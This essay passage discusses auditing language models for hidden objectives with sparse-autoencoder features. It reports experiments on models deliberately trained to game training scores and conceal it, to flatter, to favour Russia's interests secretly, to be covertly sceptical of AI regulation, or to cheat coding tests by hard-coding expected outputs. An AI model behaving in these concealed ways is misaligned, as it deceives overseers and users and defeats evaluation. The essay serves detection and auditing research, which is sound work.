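In an auditing exercise, researchers give a model a hidden fault and ask others to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model trained to game the scores used in its training and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. This is good evidence that people can uncover a concealed fault with suitable tools. The teams only had to identify the objective, so the result doesn't show that they could predict the model's answer to a particular prompt.

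Sheshadri and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. The investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool, then make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second AI wrote varied openings for the model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

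Feature labels did help in one case, raising the investigator's success from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs on a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The tool showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These prompted the investigator to ask the model about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

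In another case, the investigator had a relevant feature but didn't recognize its significance. The model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The tool found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never looked for the cheating. So a feature can point to a topic without showing what the model does with it.

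The tool was also designed for finding themes, not for predicting from mixed evidence. It collected the top 50 features at each token, then kept only the tokens where another language model judged that the features shared a theme, because the researchers thought the rest were probably noise. This filtering makes the output easier to read, but it may also remove tokens where unrelated features act together, and an auditor would need to see those tokens to predict the result.

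### Discovery, or prediction with an AI assistant

These results fit Peng and colleagues' view that sparse autoencoders are best suited to discovering unknown concepts. For known concepts, simpler methods often do better. In an earlier comparison that they cite, classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features did no better on 113 tasks than classifiers built on the model's ordinary activations. Mistakes also matter less in discovery, because once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can test the concept directly without the feature. Someone who predicts an output from a whole list of features has no such check, so one missing or mislabelled feature may reverse their answer.

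On this view, auditors should treat features as leads to investigate. But auditors often have questions about known concepts, such as whether a model will explain how to make a poison. Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers consider such problems the most important. They also note that results with known concepts are improving, so the division may not last.

Another answer is to let an AI assistant combine the features. It could read 6,500 labels, calculate the effects of 2,080 pairs and run experiments on the model. *ADAG* (2026) already uses Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise groups of features in attribution graphs. Sheshadri and colleagues think agents may need less help with their tools as they become more capable, and their investigator was a small model by the standards of late 2026. Better assistants will probably get much more out of these features, but an assistant that summarises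 a graph well may still make incorrect predictions.

Suppose an assistant reports that a model will refuse a request for a poison recipe in a short story because its "dangerous chemicals" feature outweighs its "fiction" feature. The auditor should test this explanation, since she can't judge it by whether it sounds reasonable. She should choose new requests herself, have the assistant commit to predictions about whether the model will refuse them, and then run the model. The assistant should also predict without the features and with a placebo, such as features from unrelated requests, to show whether the real features improve its predictions.

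She would also have to check the features that decide the prediction. She can look at texts where "fiction" is active to see whether the label fits, then switch the feature off in the original model to see whether the answer changes. She should also switch off "fiction" and "dangerous chemicals" together, in case they interact. She also needs to know what the assistant left out, including weak features, tokens without a clear theme and the part of the activations that the autoencoder did not capture.
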